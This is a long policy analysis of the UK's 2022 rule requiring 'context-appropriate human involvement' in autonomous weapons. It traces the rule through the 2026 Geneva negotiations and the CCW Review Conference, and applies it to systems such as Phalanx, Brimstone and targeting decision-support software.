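Since 2025 the government has put much more money into autonomous systems. The UK government's *Major £5 billion technology investment accelerates UK defence innovation* reports that more than £4 billion for them accompanied the Strategic Defence Review of June 2025. The review also proposed a £1 billion "digital targeting web" to connect weapons systems. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* argues that these plans endanger the principles of distinction and precautions, which require human judgement. In 2026 the UK Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* raised the totals to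 over £5 billion for autonomous systems and £1.8 billion for the targeting web, both over four years.

The targeting web will link sensors to decision-makers and weapons so that forces can strike faster. The 2022 sentence is about weapons that identify, select and attack targets, so it doesn't clearly cover software in the web that only recommends targets, although the five ethical principles do. A new task force for rapid AI delivery will also work on swarms of uncrewed systems, some of which could fall under the 2022 sentence if they carry weapons.

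In May 2026 Al Carns, then armed forces minister, seemed to question the policy itself. After a drone industry summit in Riga, he told the Financial Times that there must always be a human in the loop, but that forces need "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required" (*UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*). He argued that adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop". He added that some British missiles could already fly forward, identify targets and strike them. He didn't name any, but Brimstone fits the description.

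Carns insisted that this was consistent with government policy, and on the most natural reading he was right. The 2022 policy permits a weapon to operate with nobody in the loop if people have exercised enough control through its parameters. His other statement, that there must always be a human in the loop, is stricter than the policy.

Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that officials were considering lifting requirements that humans always choose targets. The 2022 paper contains no such requirement, at least if choosing a target means picking out the individual object. But the Financial Times also reported that some officials wanted human involvement to become optional. That would be a real change, because a weapon with no supervisor and no limits set by a commander would fit neither of the ministry's examples.

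Three weeks before Carns spoke, two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility had hit one in Latvia instead. Ukraine's government blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials said one theory in the Latvian military was that the drones had locked on to the wrong facility by themselves, possibly because of jamming. If so, they hit the right type of target but in the wrong country. An army that relies on parameters needs to know that the geographical limit will still work when the enemy attacks the navigation system.

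Some evidence supports Carns's argument about adversaries. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, cite reporting that an autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026 with no human involvement. This shows that British forces may face such weapons, and it may justify faster defences against them. It doesn't show that British weapons need equally loose limits, because a gun that shoots down drones can operate automatically while people keep control over strikes on the ground.

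### The policy in December 2026

The government changed soon after the interview. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) reports that by September Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and Wes Streeting had become the third defence secretary of the summer. In August Burnham signed an agreement that lets the United Kingdom train its military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, and in September he announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more openness alongside this investment.

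Ministers have said little since then about human control of weapons. UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026) records a Foreign Office answer on 20 October to an MP who asked how the government was working with other countries to regulate military AI. The minister, Uma Kumaran, said the United Kingdom promotes "safe, legal and ethical" development and use, and listed its work at the UN and with NATO. She did not mention human control or involvement, but the question was about international cooperation, so the omission is weak evidence of any change.

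On 30 November Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned about AI that improves itself without human direction. The themes he proposed for the agreement, such as human oversight and independent checks, are not specific to weapons. Even if the eventual agreement covers military systems, a proposal to other governments doesn't change the Ministry of Defence's own rule.

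The June 2022 sentence therefore still appears to be in force. No minister has announced its withdrawal, and Carns said in May that the government would stick to its existing rules. But two processes could affect it. In February 2026 the government began a review of the regulations on uncrewed and autonomous military systems, to make them "fit for the current era of threat". Such regulations also cover matters like safe flying, so the review may not cover decisions about targets. The UK Ministry of Defence has also promised a new strategic approach to AI, with policy frameworks on "Dependable AI" and "Responsible Use of AI", which are the subjects of JSP 936 and the 2022 paper.

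The new frameworks could allow more weapons to operate without supervision, without changing the 2022 sentence, if people set adequate parameters. Making human involvement optional would require a bigger reversal, because the government would also have to abandon its statement that using weapons without such involvement could not satisfy the basic principles of IHL.

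## The dispute over the wording in Geneva

The term "context-appropriate", which Britain used in its 2022 policy, appeared in the drafts under negotiation in Geneva in 2024, the year Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Group of Governmental Experts, introduced the rolling text. A draft from that year asked for "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement", close to the British phrase. According to Digital Watch, another early version would have banned weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". In 2025 the wording became "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

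Replacing "involvement" with "control" makes the standard stricter. The crew that fuels a loitering munition, for example, is involved in the attack but does not control what the munition hits.

The chair then tried to find out what the new phrase required. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks, lists the questions he put to delegations in 2025. He asked whether people must always have direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether they could exercise control earlier and indirectly. He also asked which features of the context should decide how much control was necessary, and when.

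By September 2026 most delegations that spoke on the first question had answered no. Even Ireland and Norway, which wanted strong wording, accepted that control need not be direct or constant. The third question proved harder. By then the chair had dropped "context-appropriate" and put context into a separate paragraph, directing states to consider a range of factors, including the operational context and the weapon's characteristics and capabilities. Sri Lanka objected that armed forces could easily invoke "operational context" to lower the threshold for control. The objection was fair, because the paragraph listed factors without indicating how any of them should change the answer.

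### Which words "human" describes

On 1 September 2026 delegations debated the chair's proposal to change "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". The change would make "human" describe only "judgement" instead of both nouns, so a reader could take "control" to include something a machine does by itself. The position of "human" matters more than the order of the nouns. The early version, "human control and judgement", also put control first, but it was clear that the control was human.

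Israel supported the change. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegation feared that the old phrase, read as a single concept, suggested continuing human control over a weapon while it operates. A state that had carefully set a munition's target profile, area and timer might then be accused of breaking the standard because nobody was watching the munition. Australia also supported the change and held that control and human judgement are a means of complying with IHL, not a separate legal obligation. Norway acknowledged that some states saw the old wording as the hallmark of a new legal standard.

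Pakistan feared the opposite reading, that writing "human judgement" but only "control" would suggest that a machine could control itself. It argued that people take control measures just as they make judgements: they limit the area and duration of the weapon's use, set its target profile and keep the ability to switch it off. Pakistan also wanted judgement to come first, because people have to work out what the law requires before they can make a weapon comply with it.

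Criminal liability depends on a person's intent and knowledge. Sri Lanka argued that if control becomes a purely technical exercise, a court will find it much harder to hold a commander criminally responsible when the software fails.

Belgium reminded the meeting that many delegations, including its own, had first asked for "meaningful human control" and had accepted "human judgement and control" as a compromise. Norway also called the existing phrase "already a major concession" and was very sceptical of reversing its word order. But neither state refused the new order outright. Norway, Greece, Canada and Bulgaria all preferred the original order but were willing to give it up if the surrounding paragraphs were good enough.

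Most of what they wanted in return was in the next sentence of the chair's proposal, which said that "human beings exercise such control directly or indirectly". Greece said it could accept the new order because this made clear who exercises control. The sentence addresses Pakistan's first fear fairly well, but not its second, about a commander who decides in good faith that an attack will be lawful and then cannot act if things change. Ireland's proposal that people must keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement would have addressed that directly, but Singapore and Finland thought it implied continuous control, and Israel also had serious concerns about it.

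The new word order prevailed. A week later, In den Bosch presented the adopted report and described both a requirement of control and human judgement and a specification of how people exercise them. Türkiye used the same order when it put on record its understanding that the phrase creates no legal standard beyond existing IHL and does not require constant direct control.

### Britain's case for "control and human judgement"

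The United Kingdom gave the fullest argument for the new wording. Its delegate said the change better reflected how states exercise control over their armed forces and their equipment. Portugal had insisted that morning that control must be inherently human. The UK said it understood the concern, but described control by people as "only one facet" of what compliance with the law may require. It said it was critical that people keep the judgement needed to apply the law.

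It based this on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which requires people to judge the expected harm and the anticipated military advantage. Measures of control then give effect to those judgements. For example, a commander judges that a strike on an enemy radar would be lawful as long as the munition stays north of a river. A boundary in the navigation software then turns the munition back if it reaches the river.

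Britain also argued that focusing narrowly on one person at one moment would leave out an important kind of control. It wanted the wording to allow for the governance of weapons throughout their life, including testing and limits on who may change the software. The government had given the House of Lords the same broad view of "human involvement" in 2024.

The delegation therefore proposed that paragraph 35 state the law, paragraph 36 connect human judgement to the measures that carry it out, paragraph 37 list the contextual factors, and paragraph 38 describe the measures. Japan supported the link between judgement and measures because it thought this might satisfy states that considered a determination before the attack insufficient by itself.

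Britain is right that much of the control over a weapon is technical. A timer, for example, works without anyone supervising it. But Pakistan would presumably accept the timer too, because a person decided how long it should run, so in this example the two positions differ only in wording.

The British and Pakistani wordings differ in substance when software sets the limit. For example, a munition might work out its own search area from its remaining fuel and the wind. Under the British wording, that calculation could count as a measure of control if a person had judged beforehand that the result would be lawful. Under Pakistan's wording, the question would be which human had limited the area. That is the better question if nobody knew at launch where the munition might search, because a person who doesn't know the area can't judge who lives there.

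The British argument is also in tension with what the government had told Parliament. Its 2024 reply to the Lords committee committed it to "meaningful human control". Two and a half years later, its delegation preferred a phrase in which "human" described only judgement, not control. The two positions can be consistent, because a state may accept weaker wording in a negotiated text than it applies to its own forces. But the British wording in Geneva does not help anyone trying to hold the government to the stronger version.

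### What the group removed

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. 한겨레21 compared the published text (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) with the chair's draft of June 2026 and found many of the earlier safeguards missing. The table compares the GGE on LAWS's provisional draft of December 2025 with the outcome, combining 한겨레21's findings with the chair's summary and Türkiye's statement.

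| Subject | December 2025 draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Role of people | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Effects that users cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires | Use prohibited | Prohibition removed |
| Weapons that cannot comply with IHL | States must not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer them, with narrow exceptions | Removed |
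| Number of attacks | One of several limits on the scale of an operation | Removed |
| Changes a weapon makes to its own mission | No significant change without human intervention | Removed according to 한겨레21, though Türkiye cited a clause on the subject |
| Legal review of new weapons | States "should" carry it out | Kept, apparently with "must" |
| Review of modified weapons | States "should" carry it out if the change significantly affects targeting or effects | Removed |
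| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | No such rule; the June 2026 draft had one | Removed, though states must be able to understand a weapon's use and effects |
| Responsibility | Stays with people and states | Measures on responsibility kept |

There are two possible explanations for the row on changes to a weapon's own mission. Türkiye spoke a few hours before the adoption, and the United Nations transcript shows that the chair sent delegations back into another room that evening to finish the text. They may have cut the clause then, or they may have kept a weaker one, in which case 한겨레21 meant that the June wording had gone.

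One measure disappeared earlier, the December draft's instruction that states confine these weapons to a defined perimeter and restrict them to military objects. The ICRC's working paper shows that by August the list had shrunk from five measures to four. These ran from the chain of command to deactivation, with no separate item for the perimeter.

### Arguments over effects and explainability

The oldest of these rules was the ban on using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. Israel objected that the ban demanded more foresight than the law does. The United States said it duplicated another paragraph, which allows states to use these weapons only in accordance with international law.

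These objections contradict each other, because a clause that merely repeats the law can't also ask for more than the law does. Austria said the clause fully reflected existing obligations and had been in the text for a long time without any delegation questioning it. Spain and Panama complained about requests to delete so much after three years of discussion.

Singapore opposed Ireland's wording on continuing capacity but wanted to keep the word "anticipated" in the human-element paragraphs. It pointed out that the legal standard is forward-looking and does not require perfect prediction. This is a good answer to Israel's worry about surprises in battle, and redrafting the clause to make this clear would have been less drastic than removing it.

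The rule on explainability did not last as long. In *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, Acheson (2026) reports that participants at a January consultation complained that the draft left out predictability, traceability and reliability. By June the chair had added all three, along with explainability. In September Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as explainability and traceability were unclear.

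The objection had some merit, since engineers use these terms in more than one sense. In another United Nations transcript, a delegation tried to avoid this problem by tying the terms to a purpose. It suggested that a weapon need only be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and keep its effects within the law.

The remaining requirement, according to the chair's summary, is that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. This covers most of what a commander needs before launch but does little to help an investigator afterwards. Moon A-young of PEACEMOMO, a South Korean peace group that watched the session, told 한겨레21 that the deletion weakens the basis for tracing what went wrong after an accident.

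### Arguments over the other measures

States that wanted to delete the limit on the number of attacks could argue that "scale of operation" already covered it. Norway accepted the logic but wanted the limit spelled out because the paragraph was supposed to give practical guidance. The ICRC agreed that the reference was not redundant. A staff officer who reads "limit the scale of the operation" may think only of the area and the hours, while "number of attacks" would prompt the officer to ask what happens if the munitions share a fault.

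Delegations also disagreed about whether the list of measures was binding on those who accepted it. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" and "taking into account" made essential safeguards optional. The ICRC said every measure was necessary for every autonomous weapon, even if the details varied. Canada replied that the measures were not existing obligations and did not all have to be applied together. Israel wanted the introduction to read "can include, where appropriate".

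The American position was more precise than either. The United States said the law always requires three things: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and measures that limit harm to civilians. It said other measures, such as an ability to intervene after launch, depend on what is feasible. It also objected that the word "can" made one phrase about limiting a weapon's effects too weak, because people must limit those effects as far as the law requires.

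Only Belgium mentioned a gap in the September draft, which let a weapon make a substantial change to its mission if "a human" authorised it. That human could be an employee of the manufacturer who clicks to approve a request from the weapon without knowing anything about the battle. Belgium asked for the words "a human operating the system".

The deletions do not make any previously unlawful attack lawful. Attacks that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians are still prohibited, and the report is not binding by itself. But the report is the starting point for whatever states draft next, so a delegation that wants a rule on unforeseeable effects now has to win agreement to restore it. A state that opposes the rule can also point out that the group considered and removed it.

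Before the adoption, Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states to accept the draft as it stood or strengthen it, warning that "anything less" would undo progress. Three days after the adoption, it said in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* that the report did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty. Austria took much the same view, but complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

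### "A combination ... operating together"

Another late phrase in the report's description of an autonomous weapon may cause trouble. The December draft described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. In the final text, this became "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together".

Writing on EJIL: Talk!, Sari explains the difference with the example of a weather station that can send data to a missile battery, which can fire without it. The old wording excluded the station from the weapon system because a component had to be necessary for the weapon to work. The new wording excludes it less clearly, since the station and the battery operate together.

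The chair said the new words have the same meaning and avoid a term that delegations understood differently, but Sari doubts this. In a modern network, one drone may spot a vehicle, a computer at headquarters may classify it and a launcher somewhere else may fire. A minute later, a different drone and launcher may do the same work. The combination that counts as "the weapon" then changes from one strike to the next, and nobody can list its parts in advance.

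A state reviewing an autonomous weapon under Article 36 needs to know what counts as part of the weapon. If that includes every sensor that could send data to the launcher, the state may have to review equipment it never thought of as a weapon. If it includes only the launcher, the review may miss the software that chose the target.

The word "capable" widens the description further. The chair recorded that it applies to the whole definition, and that a system's purpose or primary function is irrelevant. The group considered but did not adopt proposals based on purpose. An air-defence gun with an automatic mode therefore falls within the description even if its crew always fires it by hand.

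The United Kingdom's position has changed notably since 2024, when the government objected to the Lords committee's definition partly because it depended only on what a weapon could do. In 2026 it welcomed a report whose description also depends only on what a weapon can do. The description isn't binding and leaves room for later changes, so the UK gave up less than it might appear. But the parts of its planned digital targeting web would be hard to classify under this wording.

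### American, Chinese and Danish standards

The British phrase closely resembles one used in the United States. Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The annotated edition from CNAS (2023) shows that the directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically.

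"Appropriate" in the American wording serves the same purpose as "context-appropriate" in the UK's. American officials have explained that no single level of judgement suits every weapon and every kind of fighting. They say the phrase means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control.

The American rule requires a weapon's design to let people exercise judgement, while the British wording requires people to be involved. A well-designed abort button would help a weapon meet the American design rule even if the operator never looked at the screen. Other parts of the American directive partly address this by requiring the people who authorise or use such weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

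The directive is also much more specific. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions. Senior officials have to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before service, though the directive exempts some categories, such as supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attack. Britain's 2022 policy sentence has no equivalent rules, though JSP 936 and the legal reviews serve some of the same purposes. Neither country says how much judgement or involvement is enough.

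China proposed a different threshold in a 2022 working paper, which called autonomous weapons unacceptable if they had a set of features that included lethality, no human intervention at any point in the process, no means of stopping them once started, indiscriminate effects, and an ability to learn beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all of these features to be unacceptable, the test rules out almost nothing, because any weapon with an off switch would be acceptable. The test resembles the older British definition of an autonomous weapon, which no existing system could meet.

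In September 2026, China argued that human control should be the core of the Geneva text and supported a return to "human judgement and control". But it also wanted to remove the references to duration and area. Without them, states would have more freedom to decide what human control requires, which would make the general principle easier to support.

Denmark's position is the closest to Britain's. Denmark said that IHL has no explicit rule on human judgement and control, but that using an autonomous weapon always requires "some form of human involvement". In its view, the appropriate level depends heavily on context and need not mean constant direct control. It accepted both word orders, which is consistent with thinking that the circumstances matter more than the wording.

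### The Review Conference of November 2026

The September report recommended that the CCW's Review Conference, a meeting of all the parties held every five years, endorse the agreed elements and decide by consensus how the work would continue. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting a week after the adoption, shows that states were far apart on how the work should continue.

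Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol, and said another round of discussion would not settle any of the questions the group had left open. Russia wanted the expert group to remain "a forum for discussions". It saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and thought autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. It agreed that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but held that each state should choose what form that control takes.

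Britain asked for a new mandate that would build on the report, win broad support and preserve the consensus. It did not ask for treaty negotiations. It had rejected the case for a new instrument in its 2024 reply to the Lords, and it did not withdraw that position in the September statement. China also wanted a mandate that everyone could accept.

Support for a treaty was much wider than these exchanges suggest. Halfway through the November conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favour (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting.

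The attempt failed shortly before five in the morning on Saturday 21 November, after an all-night session. The Guardian's account stresses Russian objections, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames the United States as well. Under the consensus rule, either country's objection would have been enough to block agreement. The United States was still willing to discuss the subject, since it had spent the September session proposing detailed amendments and did not block the report.

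The parties instead asked the expert group "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a report by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, says drafting will continue until 2028 and the group will recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. Ziegler (2026) describes the outcome as minimal consensus in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

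The new mandate goes a little further than the old one. Since 2023 the group had worked on "elements of an instrument", and now it has to draft the instrument itself. But the mandate postpones the hardest question, which is whether the instrument should be binding. A recommendation that it be binding will also need consensus, so any state that would not accept a treaty mandate in 2026 can block that recommendation in 2028.

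### The General Assembly and the route outside the CCW

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block a resolution. In November 2023 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to five, with eight abstentions. Britain and the United States voted in favour and Russia voted against. In 2025 the committee approved another by 156 votes to five, with the United States joining Russia in voting against.

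States have used these resolutions to request reports and organise consultations. The resolutions can't oblige a state to change its weapons, and a vote for more talks is weak evidence that a government would sign a treaty. Britain's vote in 2023 was compatible with its opposition to a new instrument.

Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one without the states that object. States have done this twice when the CCW could not agree on a ban, on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and on cluster munitions in 2008. Britain joined both treaties, while the United States and Russia joined neither. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way would probably contain stronger wording on human control, but it would not bind the countries that had resisted it. Russia told the preparatory meeting that moving the subject out of the CCW would be counterproductive. Britain called the CCW "uniquely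 suited" to the work, and so is committed for now to a forum where Russia has a veto.

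## What the British wording leaves undecided

Until negotiators in Geneva finish drafting in 2028, the limits on British autonomous weapons come from international humanitarian law and the government's own rule, which requires "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". The rule clearly requires some human involvement, but how much depends on a few words that the government has never defined precisely enough to test a weapon against.

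### Involvement in what, and appropriate to whom

"Involvement" alone is weaker than "control", as the example of the crew fuelling a munition showed. The UK government's 2024 *Input to UN Secretary-General’s Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* narrows the gap by stating that involvement "must result in meaningful human control" sufficient to satisfy British policy, ethical principles and IHL. On this reading, officials find out who was involved, then separately assess whether those people had control.

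Lord Minto, then a defence minister, put it differently, promising that the ministry would always have "context-appropriate human involvement and, therefore, meaningful human control", according to Computer Weekly. The "therefore" makes control a consequence of involvement, so nobody needs to check for control separately. Minto may have meant that the ministry checks for control before it calls any involvement appropriate. But an officer who read both statements could not tell whether they had to prove that humans had control or could assume it.

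In 2022 the UK Ministry of Defence wanted a clear account of how people exercise "human control" over AI systems, and of the limits of that control. The 2024 submission contains almost the same sentence but replaces "human control" with "governance". Governance includes committees, test reports and signatures, none of which can redirect a munition after launch. The change is unlikely to be a deliberate retreat, because the submission separately demands meaningful human control, but it seems to treat the two terms as interchangeable.

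The rule also requires involvement "in weapons", whereas in 2013 Article 36 called for control over "individual attacks". Both of the ministry's examples concern the use of a weapon, so the ministry probably did not mean that testing alone is enough. Even so, under this wording a headquarters could approve one set of parameters at the start of a campaign, such as a list of radar signals, a 50-kilometre box and a four-hour limit, and apply it to every launch.

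The UK government came closest to requiring knowledge of the particular attack when it wrote that people who decide to use these weapons must understand "the expected effect". It expects them to learn this through training, which can teach an officer what a warhead does to a van but not what is beside a particular van at the time of the attack.

The MiGFlug company blog post *The UK’s Drones Won’t Always Ask Permission to Fire* reports that the Defence Investment Plan of June 2026 foresees weapons that choose targets without a person authorising each strike. If so, the plan is consistent with the 2022 rule, which never required such authorisation.

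"Context-appropriate" sets no minimum level of human involvement. The government lists factors that shape the type and timing of involvement. In 2024 it added "temporal factors" to the list it had given Parliament, but did not say whether these call for more or less involvement. A long search is a reason for more supervision because information has more time to go out of date, while a fast missile leaves no time for supervision.

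The rule also does not say who judges whether human involvement is appropriate. In the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), the researcher and campaigner Taniel Yusef complained that the phrase leaves out which contexts count, who decides what is appropriate, how they measure it and who verifies the answer. The UK Stop Killer Robots campaign's *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”* welcomed the recognition of a line that machines should not cross, but objected that the phrase "could mean almost anything" and that the public was being told to leave the matter to the military. The ministry has since partly answered Yusef by naming officers responsible for these decisions, but they all work for the organisation that wants the weapon.

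The context can also change after someone has assessed it. Laura Nolan, a software engineer, told the committee a story she had heard from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. A navy pilot on a training flight selected a dummy missile and fired. The aircraft's software detected that the firing tube was blocked and switched to another, which held a live missile. In combat the switch would have helped, but the software could not detect that this was an exercise. The British rule does not make anyone responsible for noticing that a setting has stopped being appropriate.

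### A circular pledge

In its 2024 submission, the British government describes fully autonomous weapons as those operating "without context appropriate human involvement or outside of human responsibility and accountability". It repeats its promise not to have or develop any, and adds that no other state should.

The promise in the second half of that description rules out no weapons, on the government's own account. The government insists in the same submission that human responsibility for using a weapon "cannot be removed", however autonomous the weapon is. If that is true, no weapon can operate outside human responsibility.

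So the pledge depends on the first half. To be appropriate, human involvement must, among other things, produce enough control to satisfy British policy. But that policy requires context-appropriate human involvement, so the definition is circular. In effect, the United Kingdom promises not to own weapons with less human involvement than it considers appropriate, which any government could promise.

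Suppose the ministry bought a munition that searches 10,000 square kilometres for a day. Critics would call it fully autonomous. The ministry could reply that it was not, because people had chosen the target signals and the search area, and that this much involvement was appropriate because the enemy jams communications. It could give the same reply if a later model searched for a week. Whatever the weapon could do, the ministry would break its pledge only if it changed its own view of what was appropriate.

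Under IHL, a weapon that nobody can direct at a military objective is unlawful, whatever the ministry considers appropriate. But IHL already bound the United Kingdom before it made the pledge. The ethical principles add that people must be able to exercise judgement over a system's outcomes, without specifying who or when. Until the government defines "appropriate", the pledge rules out little that was not already illegal. It does have some political force, because a minister who had repeated it would find it embarrassing to field a weapon with no limits.

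The government has supported a definition without this fault. *Written Evidence (AIW0017)*, Minor's submission to the Lords committee, quotes a 2023 paper that Britain submitted in Geneva with the United States and four other countries. That paper describes autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". An inspector could check that by examining the weapon. A year later the UK Ministry of Defence rejected an almost identical definition from the Lords committee, in a reply that also listed the 2023 paper among Britain's contributions to the talks. This was less of a reversal than it looks, because the definition in the 2023 paper was heavily hedged, as Enemark told the committee.

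The factual definition would complicate the pledge, though, because a Phalanx on automatic meets that definition. A minister who adopted it could no longer say that Britain has no such weapons. The minister would have to say instead that Britain has some and uses them only within certain limits, and then specify those limits.

### The rule applied to four systems

The table compares four kinds of system, one of them in two modes, by what people know, how long they have and what they can still change. The last column applies the 2022 rule and the government's later explanations, but does not assess whether a particular attack would be lawful.

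| System | Information | Time | Authority | British policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx on automatic, open sea | Radar picture and known air traffic | Hours to choose the mode, seconds once a missile appears | The captain chooses the mode and can switch it off | Permits |
| Brimstone guided by laser | A view of the individual target until impact | Until launch, then the flight time | The operator picks the target and can move the laser off it | Permits |
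| Brimstone searching by radar | The latest intelligence about the area | Until launch | The crew sets the search area, then has no further say | Permits against armour in open country; otherwise unsettled |
| Radar-seeking munition, six hours, no data link | Intelligence at least six hours old by the last possible strike | Hours or days before launch | Full before launch, none afterwards | Does not settle |
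| Decision-support system, 20-second approval | A name, a picture and perhaps a score | 20 seconds | The reviewer can reject the target, if procedure allows | Does not settle |

The policy does not clearly forbid any of them.

Watts reports that Royal Navy and Royal Fleet Auxiliary ships carry the Phalanx gun in rotation, and that it can reportedly track six targets at once. Watts also reports that on automatic it engages missiles without immediate human supervision. Breeze (2023), in *AI in Weapons Systems Evidence*, describes it as under the control of an operator who decides or authorises. Both descriptions can be right, because a person decides to switch the gun to automatic and it then fires without further authorisation. This is close to the ministry's example of a ship under attack, and it is the least disputed case. Nolan told the Lords committee that campaigners were not asking anybody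 to give up missile defence.

The 2022 standard is harder to apply to a frigate moored in a port city. The government has told Parliament that a fight at sea might justify more autonomy and a complex urban area less. A fight in the harbour would be both at sea and in an urban area, and shells that miss could land on the city. The standard does not help the captain choose between automatic and manual modes.

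The Brimstone missile was designed to attack massed formations of enemy armour, according to FlightGlobal. By the time it entered RAF service in March 2005, British forces were fighting insurgents who drove ordinary vehicles among civilian traffic. To the missile's radar, according to Defense Media Network, a school bus full of children looks much the same as a pickup truck full of insurgents. The crew could choose the area the missile searched but could not program it to avoid buses. The rules of engagement required a person in the loop, who had to watch the target until impact.

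CSIS, a Washington think tank, dates the RAF's urgent request for the laser seeker to 2007, a year earlier than some accounts, and the modified missiles were in service by 2008. UST Media reports that in later operations over Syria and Iraq, crews had to identify the target visually and lock on before launch, so they did not use the missile's ability to search for targets on its own.

MBDA's *2023 BRIMSTONE datasheet* (2025) still lists that ability, as a fire-and-forget mode for attacking several targets at once. In The Telegraph's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots*, the air-power analyst Justin Bronk says that the first version of Brimstone, which experts believe Britain has supplied to Ukraine, can "go and find and kill tanks" in an area its operators assign. The 2022 policy permits this against a column of tanks on an empty plain. On a road with buses, IHL would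 very probably prohibit it, and the government's remark about urban areas also weighs against it. Even then, the crew would have set a search area, which is one of the policy's examples of human involvement.

In Afghanistan, crews did not use the autonomous mode because a definite instruction required somebody to see the target until impact. An order to ensure "appropriate involvement" would have left each crew to decide what that required.

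Before a commander launches a radar-seeking munition, staff may have studied the area for two days, so the commander may know far more at launch than any reviewer in a hurry. But that knowledge goes out of date as the munition searches. At the hourly chances used earlier, 2% in a quiet place and 10% in a busy one, the chance that civilians have moved close to the radar reaches 11% or 47% after six hours. A commander can set parameters for a search over a desert or over a string of towns, and the policy does not specify when setting them stops being control.

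*Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes a Russian drone strike that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. The drones were beyond their operators' control, and their developers had trained them to attack fuel canisters, which had been spotted near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded beside the three civilians as they ran for shelter. Moffett thinks that treating every fuel canister as a target was probably a war crime. The strike is much harder to condemn under the British wording than under the law, because people had apparently chosen a type of target and a place to look for it, and a Russian officer could call that appropriate to a battlefield full of jamming.

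As with the digital targeting web, the 2022 rule does not clearly cover decision-support software, which only recommends targets, or the launcher, which fires but does not select targets. Conn (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, warns that decision-support software may not count as an "autonomous weapon" because people remain in charge, but could still lead to many more civilian deaths.

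The British Army is already testing something like this. Drone Wars UK's *Drone footage shows ‘manifestly unlawful’ US strike on civilians* describes Asgard, a prototype network that uses AI to identify targets, rank them and suggest weapons. The head of the Army, General Sir Roly Walker, said it cuts the digital targeting chain from hours or days to "seconds or minutes". That figure covers the whole chain, so it limits the time available to check a target but does not show how long anyone spends doing so.

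RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* (2026) calls the planned web a "targeting superstructure". If the connected system counts as one weapon, the 2022 rule applies to it, but the person who clicks "approve" then provides the required involvement. The 2024 submission partly closes the first gap by requiring appropriate involvement in the use of all weapons systems, but it leaves open whether 20 seconds is appropriate. Before the strikes on Iran, American staff had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets in days, according to Bloomberg's investigation as quoted in Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*. People were involved in all of those approvals, but Bloomberg reported that the same work had taken weeks or months in earlier wars.

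A commander who studies a desert for two days and then lets a munition search it for targets probably has more control over the attack than an officer who approves a target in 20 seconds, though the officer is more visibly involved.

### What officers and campaigners asked to know

In September 2022, three months after the policy appeared, a member of the House of Lords asked how the government would elaborate on "context appropriate human involvement" to guide officials and officers on which weapons, practices and uses were acceptable. Goldie (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons*, replied for the government that officials were exploring how to deliver the policy, and that this work would include "further elaboration" of the concept. On whether particular weapons were acceptable, Goldie pointed to military lawyers' legal reviews, which inform the instructions for using each weapon.

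The second part of the answer is more informative because it implies that British forces may have definite limits for individual weapons, even though the general rule has none. For example, a missile's instructions might forbid using its search mode near roads. But Goldie had moved from what is acceptable to what is lawful, and the policy is presented as more demanding than the law because it also appeals to British values.

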